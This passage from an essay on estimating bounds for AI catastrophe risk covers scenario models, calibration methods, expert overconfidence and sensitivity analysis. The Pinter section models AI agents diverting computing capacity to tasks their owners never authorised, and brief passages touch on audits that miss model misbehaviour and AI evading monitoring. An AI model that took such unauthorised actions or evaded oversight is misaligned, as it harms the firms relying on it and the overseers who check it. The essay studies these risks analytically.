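EleutherAI proposes a measurement that could separate the true share from observability. Developers would preserve old models and the settings in which people used them, then re-audit the models with each new generation of tools. If new audits of the same model eventually stop finding more misbehaviour, the total is probably close to the true amount. Comparing that total with the original audit's findings would show how much the original audit missed. In Anthropic's published audits, scores for the same model have tended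 to rise with newer tools, so they have not yet levelled off. Even if this method works, it would give the true share only after a delay.

### Fixing every value

Other modellers choose one value for each parameter and present the result as a scenario. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models an agreement between two rival powers to pause frontier AI in this way. Gan takes his starting values largely from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. He assumes that, at full speed, AI takes 18 months to go from automating software engineering to surpassing top human experts, with a 75% probability of catastrophe along the way. He also assumes that the country in second place is six months behind.

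Computing power keeps growing during the pause, so the later a country secretly resumed development, the faster it would catch up with the frozen frontier. The time needed falls from 12 months at the start of the pause to 5.74 months two years later. Once it drops below 6.89 months, the countries would lose more by deterring a secret advance than they gain from cooperating. In the example, the agreement can therefore be sustained for 18.9 months.

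Gan says these numbers describe a scenario and are not estimates, and he labels each input as a target, an assumption, a fitted value or an implication of the model. Readers need that warning because "18.9 months" looks precise but depends heavily on the assumed cost of monitoring. If monitoring costs half as much, the agreement is supportable for 31.8 months, and if it costs twice as much, it isn't supportable at all. A scenario can show why an agreement might weaken with time, but not how long a real one would last, since nobody has ruled out other input values.

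### Varying one unknown

In the companion paper *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, Gan (2026) singles out one unknown, the productivity of safety research, and gives it no probability distribution. In the model, a regulator wants to promise limits on both the monthly risk of catastrophe and the delay to development. Gan requires the promise to hold at every productivity the regulator cannot rule out, so whether the regulator can make it depends on the lowest of these values.

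The calculation starts from the most capable model in the scenario. Without any safety research, its hazard rate would be 2.82 a month, while the limit is 0.0492. (A hazard rate can exceed 1 because it is the rate at a given instant, not the probability over a whole month.)

1. Safety research has to cut the hazard by a factor of 2.82 / 0.0492, or about 57. On a logarithmic scale, that takes ln 57, or about 4.05 units of safety knowledge.
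2. Productivity is set to 1 at the value that fits the AI Futures Project's judgements. At that productivity, a laboratory using all its computing power for safety gains at most 0.236 units a month, so it needs at least 17.2 months.
3. Development would take 18 months at full speed and the regulator allows 12 months of delay, which makes 30 months in total.
4. The promise is therefore impossible if productivity is below 17.2 / 30, or about 0.57.

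The 0.57 is only a necessary condition, because a laboratory that spent everything on safety would never develop the model. Gan also describes a policy in which the laboratory does only safety research for a year, then follows the original development schedule a year late, using the computing power accumulated in the meantime. The laboratory can keep both promises this way if productivity is at least 0.69. At that productivity, the probability of catastrophe is 8%, compared with 75% for full-speed development in the main scenario.

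This is similar to reporting a risk range. The regulator only needs to know whether there is a good reason to exclude productivities below 0.57 or 0.69, not how likely each productivity is. That is a much narrower question than how likely catastrophe is, and people with very different views of the risk could look for evidence on it together.

But the other parameters stay fixed, and some of them are at least as contested. Gan reruns the scenario with full-speed probabilities of 25%, 10% and 5% and finds the same productivity bounds, because he lowers the monthly limit in proportion to the hazard. If the limit stayed at 0.0492 while the hazard fell to match a 25% probability, with the productivity scale unchanged, step 4 would give about 0.35 instead of 0.57. A regulator with a fixed limit in mind would therefore still have to settle part of the dispute over the overall risk.

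### Asking language models for ranges

In *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline*, Pinter (2026) gets his parameter values from language models. Pinter, an economist at the Bank for International Settlements, models firms whose AI agents may divert computing capacity from useful work to a task the owners never authorised. More diversion raises the probability of a "common loss", which he defines as an event that destroys at least 5% of total output. This is far milder than the catastrophes in the other models.

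He collected twelve assessments, three from each of four language models, for an imagined population of 10,000 software firms over one year. One question was how likely a common loss would be if agents diverted 10% of capacity. The model converts the answer p into a probability at any other level of diversion d:

probability of a common loss = 1 − (1 − p)^(d / 10%)

In one assessment, p is 1% and the model's equilibrium diversion is about 2%. The probability of a common loss is then 1 − 0.99^0.2, or 0.2%.

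Across the twelve sets of central answers, the probability ranges from 0.10% to 1.33%. The range is narrow mainly because the language models gave low estimates of how much agents would divert, and Pinter acknowledges that low diversion is largely an input. The twelve sets of answers are not independent evidence, for the same reasons as in Kauk's survey of 241 language models.

The language models also supplied 36 scenarios, two of which imply common-loss probabilities of about 68% and 83%. The range from the central answers leaves these two out, although they came from the same models. Someone reporting a risk range would have to include them until there was an agreed reason not to, so the upper end would be at least 83%.

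Pinter also combined parameter values taken from the separate ranges that one respondent had given. This combination has three equilibria, each with a different level of diversion and therefore a different risk. No respondent proposed the combination, and the survey provides no probability for it. It shows that one set of parameter values may not determine a single risk, in which case an analyst looking for bounds would have to check every equilibrium.

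### How closely a curve must fit the past

Unlike estimates of catastrophe, forecasts of AI progress can be compared with a record of past progress, but people have still disagreed about what counts as an acceptable fit. The best-known dispute concerns AI 2027, a scenario of rapid progress that the AI Futures Project published in 2025. Its timeline model estimates when AI will become a superhuman coder, partly by extrapolating the trend in the length of tasks AI can complete.

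In June 2025, a critic writing as titotal objected to the curves behind that model's forecast in *A deep critique of AI 2027’s bad timeline models* and argued that most of the objections still applied after the team updated the model that month. *The practical value of flawed models*, a response by someone who had also examined the code, lists several of the objections, including that the team gave about 40% probability to a curve that reaches infinity within a few years, whatever its starting point, and that the curve it had shown the public differed from the one in its simulations.

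A curve can behave like this if each doubling takes less time than the one before. If the first doubling takes five months and each later one takes 10% less time than the last, infinitely many doublings take 5 / (1 − 0.9), or 50 months. The starting length of the tasks doesn't appear in that sum, so changing it by a factor of a thousand would not change the date when the curve reaches infinity. Even excellent data on what AI can do today would therefore have very little influence on the forecast.

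In *Response to titotal’s critique of our AI 2027 timelines model*, the AI 2027 team disagreed with most of the criticisms and said the mistakes did not make the model bad. It accepted some limitations and a few errors. Correcting these, together with problems another critic had found, moved one version's median date for a superhuman coder from August 2027 to November 2029. The team also argued that the alternative to modelling is intuition alone, which it considered worse than intuition with a model.

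*Analyzing a critique of the AI 2027 timeline forecasts* attributes much of the disagreement to different views of how closely calculations and graphs should match past data, and suggests that titotal sometimes demands too close a match. In history matching, the analyst has to decide this beforehand by stating the observation error, the model discrepancy and a cut-off. If both sides had agreed on those numbers first, they could have checked which curves passed. They might still have disagreed about the model discrepancy, because someone who expects AI progress to accelerate has a reason to accept a poorer fit to data from before the acceleration.

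## How the true values can be ruled out

A risk range is useful as a bound only if the truth lies inside it. Write x* for the true parameter values and p(x*) for the probability of catastrophe that the model gives at those values. The range is certain to contain the actual risk if three conditions hold:

1. The model is adequate, meaning that p(x*) equals the actual risk and the check outputs at x* are close enough to reality for the criteria to judge them fairly.
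2. The starting ranges include x*.
3. Every criterion is correct, meaning that none of them rejects x*.

If the starting ranges include x* and no criterion rejects it, x* is in the retained region, so its risk, p(x*), lies within the range the analyst reports. If the model is inadequate, the range may still contain p(x*), but p(x*) may be far from the actual risk.

The range can also contain the true risk by luck. Suppose that in the invented incident model there are really 20 incidents a year and one in a hundred ends in catastrophe, so the ten-year risk is 86%. Criterion A rules out this combination because it allows at most ten incidents a year. But it does not rule out two incidents a year with one in ten ending in catastrophe, which gives the same risk. A wide range is much more likely than a narrow one to contain the true risk by luck.

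The starting ranges can exclude the true values, and no later step will restore them. For example, EleutherAI sampled evasion only up to 5.48 times monitoring, although it saw no strong reason to rule out 10 times.

The guarantee doesn't come with a probability. Iskauskas and colleagues point out that the retained region has no "coverage", the statistical term for how often a procedure's answer contains the truth. To work out the coverage, an analyst has to know how often each criterion is wrong.

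### How small errors add up

Suppose each criterion has a 5% chance of rejecting the true values. With k criteria, the chance that at least one rejects them can be as high as 5k%, or 50% for ten criteria.

The total is that high only if no two criteria fail together. With ten criteria, it is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or 40%, if they fail independently, and 5% if they always fail together. Experts with the same training probably tend to be wrong together, but a panel seldom knows how much its errors overlap, so 5k% is the safe figure. To keep the total at or below 5% with ten criteria, each could have at most a 0.5% chance of being wrong. It would be hard for anyone's judgement to be that reliable.

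### A comparison on climate aerosols

With enough data, an analyst can avoid the accumulation by combining all the comparisons into a single test. *Statistical constraints on climate model parameters using a scalable cloud-based inference framework* (Carzon, Abreu et al., 2023) did this for aerosols, the fine particles of smoke, salt and sulphate that affect how much sunlight reaches the ground. It compared a climate model with two weeks of satellite measurements over the South Atlantic and central Africa. The study varied 17 parameters, trained emulators on 221 existing runs and used them to test 5,000 new combinations of parameter values.

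For each combination, they divided every miss by its expected size, squared the results and added them up over all places and times. If the combination is the true one and the errors are independent and normally distributed, this total follows a chi-square distribution. They discarded a combination if its total was above the 95th percentile of that distribution. The true combination therefore has a 95% chance of being kept, however many measurements go into the total.

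This is called the strict bounds method, and the surviving set is a 95% confidence set. For any output, the range from its minimum to its maximum over the set will contain the true value at least 95% of the time. This property would make a risk range much easier to defend.

The test put no firm limit on any single parameter, because the other 16 could compensate. But it ruled out the combination of a lot of aerosol from vegetation and slow removal of larger particles, which would have made the air much hazier than the satellites measured.

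Johnson and colleagues had earlier applied history matching to aerosols. For each combination of parameter values, they ignored a set number of the largest misses and compared the next largest with a cut-off, usually 3.5. They adjusted the number ignored and the cut-off until a fixed share of combinations, such as 40%, remained. This procedure always produces a constraint, but the probability that the constraint contains the true values is unknown.

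Carzon and colleagues adapted it to give it a stated error rate. Their tuning parameter q is roughly the share of the largest misses to ignore, so the test uses the largest miss at q = 0 and the median miss at q = 0.5. For each q, they could simulate how large the miss used by the test would be at the true combination and set the cut-off so that 95% of the simulations passed.

The choice of q made a substantial difference:

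- With q = 0.5, the constraints were looser than those from strict bounds.
- With q close to 0, the test ruled out too much. The largest of thousands of misses depends on very rare errors, and real errors of that kind are often larger than a normal distribution would suggest.
- With q = 0.25, the constraints resembled those from strict bounds. Carzon and colleagues chose this value for that reason, so the resemblance does not independently confirm either method.

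All of these tests have the same 95% target, but they keep different regions. Carzon and colleagues see no obvious way to choose the best q, because a low q makes the test vulnerable to rare large errors and a high q reduces its power to rule out values.

The strict bounds method also has weaknesses. It assumes that errors at neighbouring places and times are independent, which the researchers call a simplification. If the model gets the smoke wrong one afternoon, it will probably get it wrong the next morning too. The researchers also estimated the discrepancy from the same measurements, choosing the variance that made the best-fitting combination most likely. With that variance, the best combination passes the test almost automatically, so the method would seldom reject the whole model. They also dropped about 2% of the grid points because no combination came close to matching them.

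To calibrate its criteria, a panel that relies on judgement needs evidence about how often people are wrong when they call something implausible. It can't calibrate them by simulation, because it has no distribution of errors to simulate.

### How often the implausible happens

Someone who gives a 98% range for a quantity is saying that values outside it are implausible, and the true value should fall outside only 2% of the time. *The Expected Value of Information and the Probability of Surprise* (Hammitt and Shlyakhter, 1999) reviews the classic tests of such ranges, which both experts and lay people took. *Assessing uncertainty in physical constants* (Henrion and Fischhoff, 1986) tests physicists' published error margins for quantities such as the speed of light by counting how often a later measurement lay more than 2.3 standard deviations from the earlier one, which should also happen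 about 2% of the time.

Newer studies find the same problem. *How well did experts and laypeople forecast* compares 75% ranges for four Covid-19 outcomes with what happened, and *Fermian guesstimation can boost the wisdom-of-the-inner-crowd* compares participants' 90% ranges for general quantities with the true values.

| Judgement | Should fall outside | Fell outside |
|---|---|---|
| 98% ranges in the classic tests | 2% | 20–45% |
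| Error margins on physical constants | 2% | 10–40% |
| 75% ranges from 93 Covid-19 experts | 25% | About 55% |
| 90% ranges in the guesstimation experiment | 10% | About 65–70% |

Experts' ranges contain the true value more often than other people's do, but still not often enough. Three of the four Covid-19 outcomes should have fell within each person's ranges, but the average was 1.82 for experts and 0.49 for people without expertise. People are also overconfident when the stakes are high. Friedman (2025), in *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think*, analyses more than 60,000 judgements by national security officials from over forty NATO allies and partners and finds them overwhelmingly overconfident, although he thinks the problem can be reduced.

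Weather forecasters are the best-known exception. They make many similar forecasts and soon find out whether they were right. Doctors' estimates of their patients' chances of survival have also been reasonably accurate. A panel judging the risk of AI catastrophe gets hardly any practice with this kind of feedback.

Shlyakhter also proposed a formula for how often large errors happen when the stated standard deviation is too small by a random factor. Under a normal distribution, an error exceeds two standard deviations about 5% of the time. In his formula, this rises to about 25% with the setting that fits physical measurements and almost 50% with the setting that fits forecasts of population and energy use. For errors beyond three standard deviations, the usual cut-off in history matching, it gives about 10% and 32% respectively. The 4.9% limit used to justify that cut-off does not apply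 here because it assumes that the stated variances are right.

These error rates may overstate how often a criterion is wrong when a whole panel has accepted it. Most of the ranges came from individuals aiming at a stated level of confidence, such as 75% or 98%, whereas a panel can deliberately set wide limits and require everyone to agree. But if each of five agreed criteria still had a 20% chance of being wrong, and the errors were independent, the true values would satisfy all five only about a third of the time.

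### When forecasters ruled out AI progress

The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives evidence on AI itself. It reviews the 38 of 172 questions that had resolved from the institute's 2022 tournament of 169 domain experts and superforecasters. One question was when AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad. AI systems reached gold-medal level in July 2025. The experts had given that outcome a probability of 8.6%, and the superforecasters 2.3%.

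Suppose a panel had agreed to treat anything below 5% as implausible. The superforecasters would have discarded every model that predicted the gold medal, and the experts would have kept them. The three other AI outcomes in the review, all benchmark scores, surprised people less:

| Outcome | Domain experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Olympiad gold by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
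| Score on MMLU (questions from many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score on QuALITY (reading long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

Events with a 2.3% probability sometimes happen, so the gold medal alone doesn't prove the superforecasters were overconfident. A proper test would measure what share of all the events they considered that unlikely occurred. Many low-probability events in the tournament did not occur, which is partly why individual forecasters failed to beat a simple rule that predicted no change. So "implausible" was often accurate, but much less so for AI progress, where the errors all went in the same direction.

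Forecasters made the opposite mistake about climate technology. The median superforecaster expected machines to capture 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, and the median expert expected 0.60 million. The actual figure was 0.01 million. A panel therefore can't avoid ruling out the true values by always moving its limits toward faster technological progress.

Forecasters have continued to underestimate AI since then. In a survey from November and December 2025, reported in the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, the median expert expected the best score on a set of very hard programming problems to be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed. A reader pointed out that this meant five problems out of fifteen, and that earlier models had already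 solved three between them, so the jump was smaller than it looks. Some experts who answered 14% might well have accepted 33% as possible, since a median forecast is not a limit on what is plausible.

Panel members also change their minds. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports that both groups raised their expectations of AI's impact over the nine months ending in spring 2026. A panel that set its criteria at the start of that period might have rejected values that its members would accept by the end.

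### Errors in the model's structure

If the model is wrong, even perfect criteria can rule out the true values. History matching allows for model error through a discrepancy term, but estimating that term requires observations. Carzon and colleagues had thousands of measurements, so after allowing for error from the satellites and emulators, they could attribute the remaining error to discrepancy and other unmeasured sources.

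This is difficult even with good data, because the discrepancy and the parameters are confounded, as *History matching with probabilistic emulators and active learning* notes. If people observe five incidents a year, the true rate in the model might be five. It might also be three, if the model omits a source of two more. Iskauskas and colleagues had 432 measurements and still thought it unlikely that anyone could measure their models' imperfection directly. Some analysts leave the discrepancy out. *Improving Policy-Oriented Agent-Based Modeling with History Matching* (2025) assumes there is none because earlier work with the model had matched the data.

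We have no observed value to compare with the model's output for the probability of a catastrophe that has never happened, so the record is as consistent with an enormous discrepancy as with a tiny one. A good match on the check outputs helps only a little, because a model could correctly predict the number of incidents and still be wrong about how many become catastrophic.

The incident model, for example, assumes a constant rate of catastrophes. Suppose the parties had good reason to conclude that the present rate is at most one in a thousand years. Under the model, the ten-year risk would then be at most 1%. But if the rate starts at that limit and doubles every year as AI becomes more capable, the expected number of catastrophes over the next ten years is 0.001 × (2¹⁰ − 1)/ln 2, or about 1.48. The risk is then 77%, far above the 1% limit. The parties could not tell which case they were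 in from the last three years' record, because the chance of no catastrophe in that period is 99.7% if the rate is constant and 99.9% if it doubles.

An older exercise shows how model structure affected an actual AI risk estimate. It was based on Joseph Carlsmith's 2021 model, which treats catastrophe from power-seeking AI as a series of steps that must all happen and multiplies their probabilities. In 2022, a modeller with a background in health economics surveyed people interested in AI risk and put their average answers into a model of this kind, which gave a 9.8% risk of catastrophe from out-of-control AI.

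He then added timing to the model, so that whichever came first of AI catastrophe, a complete solution to alignment, or an unrelated catastrophe prevented the other two. He kept the step probabilities fixed at their averages, while the simulation drew dates from the survey responses. The risk of AI catastrophe fell by about a third, to 6.7%.

The dates explain most of the change. The median respondent expected catastrophe between 2054 and 2057 and a solution to alignment in 2060, so in a model that used only the medians, the solution would always arrive too late. But about 20% of respondents expected the solution first, and drawing from all the responses gave those cases some weight. Part of the risk also moved to other disasters, so the total risk to humanity fell by less than a third.

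These figures are out of date, since they reflect what people believed before the release of GPT-4. The modeller also admitted that he was no expert on AI and that treating alignment as a single event was probably unrealistic. So 6.7% isn't necessarily a better estimate than 9.8%. But he used the same survey for both, and a range built by varying the step probabilities in the original model would not have captured the effect of this change in structure.

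Other changes can matter far more. If a catastrophe requires six independent steps, each with a 50% chance, its probability is 1.6%, but if avoiding it requires six such steps, the probability of catastrophe is 98.4%.

### Empty and very small regions

If elimination leaves no parameter values, at least one of the three conditions has failed: the model is inadequate, the starting ranges missed the true values, or a criterion was wrong. *Feature calibration for computer models* (2023) calls this "the terminal case". *Improving Policy-Oriented Agent-Based Modeling with History Matching* recommends revisiting both the model and its discrepancy.

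History matching can conclude that no best combination exists even when one should, as van der Velden and colleagues observe. An empty region doesn't show why every combination was ruled out, but the analyst can look for the cause by removing one criterion at a time and seeing when combinations reappear. Suppose the parties add a criterion to the incident model that rules out fewer than 20 incidents a year, because newspapers report at least that many. This contradicts criterion A, which allows at most ten. Removing either criterion brings combinations back, so the parties should find out whether they and the newspapers mean the same thing by an incident.

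A very small region can come from a flawed model and still look like a precise answer. Suppose the added rule had set the minimum at 9.9 instead. The incident rate would then have to lie between 9.9 and 10. If the true rate is 20, every value in that interval is about half the true rate, and the interval is narrow only because two rules nearly contradict each other. Adding more criteria to a flawed model will often shrink the region to almost nothing before it disappears. Carzon and colleagues warn that constraints on an imperfect model with many parameters can become inconsistent.

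The size of the region is therefore a poor guide to accuracy, because a small region can result from bad criteria applied to a bad model as well as from good evidence about a good one.

### When nobody would be left to keep the record

Criterion B rejects catastrophe rates above about one a year because three years without a catastrophe would then have been very unlikely. But a catastrophe that killed everyone would have left nobody to observe it, so the criterion could rule out the true rate.

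If the true rate were 1.5 catastrophes a year in a large number of worlds, and every catastrophe killed everyone, only 1.1% of those worlds would survive three years. In the surviving worlds, the parties would apply criterion B and wrongly discard the true rate. The criterion would therefore be wrong in 1.1% of all the worlds, but in every world where someone is alive to apply it. Whether survival is a good criterion depends on which worlds should count.

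Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010), in *Anthropic Shadow*, argue that the record of past disasters is biased for this reason. Suppose a kind of disaster had a probability P of happening in some past period and would have prevented human observers from existing with probability Q. The chance that observers find such a disaster in their past is:

P(1 − Q) / (1 − PQ)

With P = 0.5 and Q = 0.9, this is 0.05/0.55, or about 9%. Observers who used 9% as their estimate of P would underestimate it by a factor of 5.5. As Q approaches 1, the chance of finding any trace falls to zero, however common the disaster is. On this view, the deadlier a disaster is, the less people should be reassured by not finding it in their past.

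Teruji Thomas replies in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow* that this does not bias estimates of risk the way survivorship bias does. An example from the philosopher John Leslie illustrates the reply. Fifty marksmen fire at a prisoner and all miss. The prisoner couldn't have observed being dead, but he still has an excellent reason to suspect that they meant to miss.

The shadow argument leaves out the evidence from survival itself. Given that people are alive, three years without a fatal catastrophe are certain whether the catastrophe rate is 1.5 a year or 0.01, so the record doesn't favor either rate. But the probability of being alive is 1.1% under the high rate and 97% under the low one, so survival shifts the odds against the high rate by a factor of about 87. Someone may count survival as part of the record or as a separate fact, but has to count it exactly once. The formula with P and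 Q correctly describes what survivors will find, but it doesn't imply that they should ignore having survived.

The reply seems right for anyone willing to treat their own existence as evidence, as the prisoner does. Philosophers disagree about when that is allowed, so a panel might not agree.

The parties can keep criterion B if the reply is right, but if the shadow argument is right, they have to drop it for catastrophes that kill everyone. At present the choice hardly matters, since dropping the criterion only moves the top of the risk range from 99.995% to almost exactly 100%. It would matter much more after thirty years without a catastrophe, because criterion B would then exclude rates above one catastrophe every ten years and cap the ten-year risk at 63%. Someone who accepts the shadow argument would still have no cap.

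Many catastrophes would leave survivors, which weakens the shadow. If catastrophes occur at a yearly rate r and a fraction Q of them leave no survivors, the chance that surviving observers have seen none in t years is exp(−(1 − Q)rt). With Q = 0.9, a panel that accepts the shadow argument could still use criterion B, but would have to raise its limit from about one catastrophe a year to about ten.

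Criteria about ordinary incidents mostly avoid the problem because people survive these incidents and can count them. The exception is when s, the fraction of incidents that are catastrophic, is close to 1. Almost every incident would then be fatal, so survivors would have seen very few incidents of any kind.

### Reducing the chance of error

The easiest way to reduce the risk of ruling out the true values is to drop criteria that don't affect the bounds. In the incident model, that means criterion A, which adds a chance of error and is useful only if the parties also want to know about the incident rate itself.

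The parties could also require a combination to fail at least two criteria before discarding it. With ten criteria that each have a 5% chance of rejecting the true combination, this lowers the maximum chance of discarding it from 50% to 25%, regardless of how the errors are related. If the errors are independent, the chance falls from 40% to about 9%.

Wider tolerances help compensate for overconfidence. Under Shlyakhter's formula, with the setting that fits physical measurements, raising the cut-off from three standard deviations to four reduces the chance of rejecting the truth from about 10% to about 4%. For forecasts of population and energy use, reducing the chance to 5% would require a cut-off of about eight standard deviations. AI forecasts may well be closer to these than to physical measurements, since they also concern how people and economies will behave.

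A panel can find out how far to widen its limits by testing its members on questions with known answers. Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi (2019) report 49 studies that tested 516 experts this way and collected 6,508 answers. Such tests would identify members whose ranges are always too narrow. They are less likely to show whose view of catastrophe is right, because the Forecasting Research Institute found almost no correlation between forecasters' short-run accuracy in its 2022 tournament and their beliefs about long-term risks.

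Widening the tolerances on check outputs doesn't fix a wrong model, so the analyst can run the elimination with several model structures and report the lowest and highest risk across all of them. This range is valid if at least one structure is adequate and its true values aren't ruled out. The structures are most useful if people who disagree build them. Three versions of the incident model with slightly different constant rates, for example, would all be wrong if the rate doubled every year.

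The whole procedure can also be tested on simulated cases where the analyst knows the true values. *Semi-automatic tuning of coupled climate models with multiple intrinsic timescales* does this with a toy atmosphere model that has four parameters. The researchers chose the true values, ran the model to produce artificial observations, and used history matching to try to recover those values. They counted an experiment as a success only if the true values survived and the search space became much smaller. The second condition is needed because a procedure that rules out nothing always keeps the true values. History matching narrowed the range of three parameters and left several separate regions for the fourth.

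For AI risk, an analyst could choose parameter values, simulate several years of incidents, and give the simulated record to a panel that doesn't know the values. The panel would set its criteria for ruling out values, and the analyst would check whether those criteria ruled out the chosen values and whether the resulting risk range contained the risk those values imply. If the criteria ruled out the chosen values in 10 of 200 trials, the estimated error rate would be 5%, give or take about three percentage points.

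The simulated worlds should come from a more complicated model than the panel's. Otherwise, the analyst is assuming that the panel's model is adequate. For example, the analyst could simulate a catastrophe rate that doubles every year and check whether a panel using the constant-rate model still gets a range that contains the true risk. A good result would show that the procedure works despite that particular error, but it could still fail because of errors that nobody thought to simulate.

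## How the bounds depend on ranges, cut-offs and criteria

A reader who distrusts a risk range will want to know which of the analyst's choices produced it. Modellers usually answer this question with a global sensitivity analysis, varying all the inputs together and measuring how much each contributes to the spread of the output. Newman, Naha and colleagues (2025), in *Global sensitivity analysis workflows and rankings*, list three uses for it: ranking inputs by importance, finding inputs that the modeller can safely hold constant, and deciding where to collect more data. A panel on AI risk would like to do all three, but the standard measures require probability distributions that its members could not agree on.

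### Why the standard measures need distributions

The best-known measure is the Sobol index, which is the share of the output's variance that comes from one input:

Sᵢ = Var(E[Y | Xᵢ]) / Var(Y)

Here Y is the output, Xᵢ is the input, and E[Y | Xᵢ] is the average output for a given value of Xᵢ. The Borgonovo index uses the output's whole distribution instead of its variance. The analyst draws the output's probability curve with every input uncertain and again with Xᵢ fixed, takes half the area between the curves, and averages this over the possible values of Xᵢ. The result is 0 if the input makes no difference and close to 1 if it almost determines the output.

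*Kernel-based ANOVA decomposition and Shapley effects* (2021) writes both measures in the same general form, as an average over the input's distribution, so neither can be computed without one.

The choice of distribution can reverse the ranking of the parameters. In the invented incident model, L is the number of incidents a year and s is the fraction that are catastrophic. The output is the logarithm of the catastrophe rate, Ls, and L runs up to 10, the limit under criterion A. If the analyst spaces both parameters logarithmically, L accounts for 26% of the variance and s for 74%. L's share rises to 80% if L has logarithmic spacing and s has natural spacing, and falls to 8% if the spacings are swapped.

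Elimination also makes L and s dependent, because Criterion B rejects high values of the product Ls and so allows a high L only with a lower s. This is a problem for Sobol indices, which require independent inputs (*Uncertainty Modeling and Analysis of the European X-ray Free Electron Laser Cavities*, 2019). Borgonovo indices don't, but they still require a distribution.

One compromise is to list several plausible distributions and repeat the analysis for each. *Functional ANOVA with Multiple Distributions* (2018) develops this approach and cites a count of nineteen distributions that researchers had assigned to climate sensitivity within ten years. The approach works if people can agree on the list, but the sceptics and the concerned participants in an AI panel might well not. Weighting the items on the list would bring back the original problem of choosing a distribution, this time over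 the list itself.

### A cyber risk model with distributions

Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) did collect distributions in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, and the effort involved helps explain why others might not. They built nine models of cyberattacks, from phishing by amateurs to espionage by states. Each model calculates expected annual losses in dollars by multiplying the number of attackers, the attempts each makes per year, the chance that an attempt succeeds, and the damage if it does.

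The researchers approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine agreed to take part. These experts covered only one of the nine models, the one for ransomware attacks on small businesses. For each factor and level of AI capability, they gave a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the truth lay between them. They then discussed their answers at a workshop and answered again. A full set of answers had 50 estimates per expert, covering ten quantities at five levels of capability. For the other eight models, the researchers used a language model playing five different experts, and one human expert checked its estimates for implausible values.

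Murray and colleagues fitted a bounded distribution to each answer and drew many random samples, taking all the factors in a sample from the same expert. The Borgonovo indices showed that no single factor was enough to explain the uncertainty in total risk. They conclude that all four factors contribute similarly, but this doesn't follow from the lack of a dominant factor alone, since the contributions could still be quite unequal.

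The indices also depend on who supplies the distributions. In the ransomware model, human experts disagreed much more about quantities, such as the number of attackers, than about probabilities. Experts simulated by a language model disagreed less with each other, and their estimates of some quantities were up to 70% lower than the human experts' estimates. A factor whose value nobody knows can therefore look unimportant because the language model gave similar answers each time. Murray and colleagues call their results illustrative and advise against using the exact numbers for decisions.

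The interviews could also have produced a simple risk range, since the experts had given the lowest and highest plausible values. But if the highest value of each of four factors is ten times its lowest, the highest product is 10,000 times the lowest. The distributions narrowed the range by treating extreme combinations as unlikely, which is reasonable only for someone who accepts those distributions.

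### Removing one criterion at a time

An analyst can test a risk range by removing a criterion, searching again for the lowest and highest risk, and then putting the criterion back. This test doesn't require distributions or weights over the parameter values, but it takes the model, the starting ranges and the other criteria as given.

Suppose the parties to the incident model add criterion C, under which a value of s above 0.001 is implausible. The table gives the highest ten-year risk under each combination of the three criteria. The lowest risk is 0.0001% in every row.

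| Criteria applied | Highest ten-year risk |
|---|---|
| None | Almost 100% |
| A (at most ten incidents a year) | Almost 100% |
| B (three years without a catastrophe) | 99.995% |
| C (at most one incident in 1,000 is catastrophic) | 63% |
| A and B | 99.995% |
| A and C | 9.5% |
| B and C | 63% |
| A, B and C | 9.5% |

When all three criteria apply, removing B changes nothing, removing A raises the maximum to 63%, and removing C raises it to 99.995%. Criterion A affects the bounds only if the parties also accept C.

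Removing criteria one at a time can also make an important criterion look minor if another nearly duplicates it. Suppose insurance claims had persuaded the parties that more than 12 incidents a year is implausible. Removing A alone would then raise the maximum only from 9.5% to 11%, but removing both limits on L would raise it to 63%. Trying every combination is safer if the model is fast enough. Ten criteria have 1,024 combinations, which is manageable for a model this simple.

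With a slow model, testing a looser criterion may require new runs, because the later emulators cover only the region that survived.

### Moving the edges of the starting ranges

The next test is to move each endpoint of the starting ranges. *Reliability sensitivity analysis based on probability distribution perturbation* (2013) notes that the main uncertainty about an input with a bounded distribution, such as a uniform one, is where the boundaries lie. This applies even more when the analyst has only the boundaries and no distribution.

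In the incident model, the lower bound comes entirely from the starting ranges. If the analyst reduces the minimum value of s tenfold, from 0.00001 to 0.000001, the lowest risk also falls tenfold, from 0.0001% to 0.00001%. Extending the range further lowers the risk proportionally, so the criteria establish no lower bound above zero.

Raising the top of L's starting range from 100 to 1,000 doesn't change the upper bound under A and B, because criterion A already limits L to 10. Lowering the top of s from 1 to 0.1 doesn't change it either, because ten incidents a year, with one in ten catastrophic, would still exceed the limit under B. Lowering the top of s to 0.01 reduces the upper bound to 63%.

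An analyst can quickly check whether the bounds on risk depend on the starting ranges by looking at the parameter values that produce each bound. If any of those values is at the edge of its starting range, the choice of that edge may have determined the bound, and the analyst should justify the edge as they would a criterion.

### Varying the cut-offs

Criterion B has two numbers that could change, the cut-off and the length of the record. Write a for the cut-off, T for the number of years without a catastrophe, and H for the number of years ahead that the parties care about. A combination survives if exp(−LsT) is at least a, so the highest surviving catastrophe rate is −ln(a)/T. Putting this rate into the risk over H years, 1 − exp(−LsH), gives:

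highest risk = 1 − a^(H/T)

The formula assumes a constant rate and holds if nothing else in the analysis excludes the highest rate. The table uses a ten-year horizon.

| Years without a catastrophe | a = 1% | a = 5% | a = 10% | a = 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 99.99998% | 99.995% | 99.95% | 90% |
| 10 | 99% | 95% | 90% | 50% |
| 30 | 78% | 63% | 54% | 21% |
| 100 | 37% | 26% | 21% | 7% |
| 284 | 15% | 10% | 8% | 2% |

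With the 5% cut-off, three years give an upper bound of 99.995% and ten years give 95%. It takes about 284 years to bring the bound down to 10%.

A three-year record is not reassuring at any defensible cut-off. Even a cut-off of 50%, which could reject the true rate almost half the time, leaves a maximum of 90%. A panel has little reason to debate whether to use 5% or 10%, since neither would change the conclusion.

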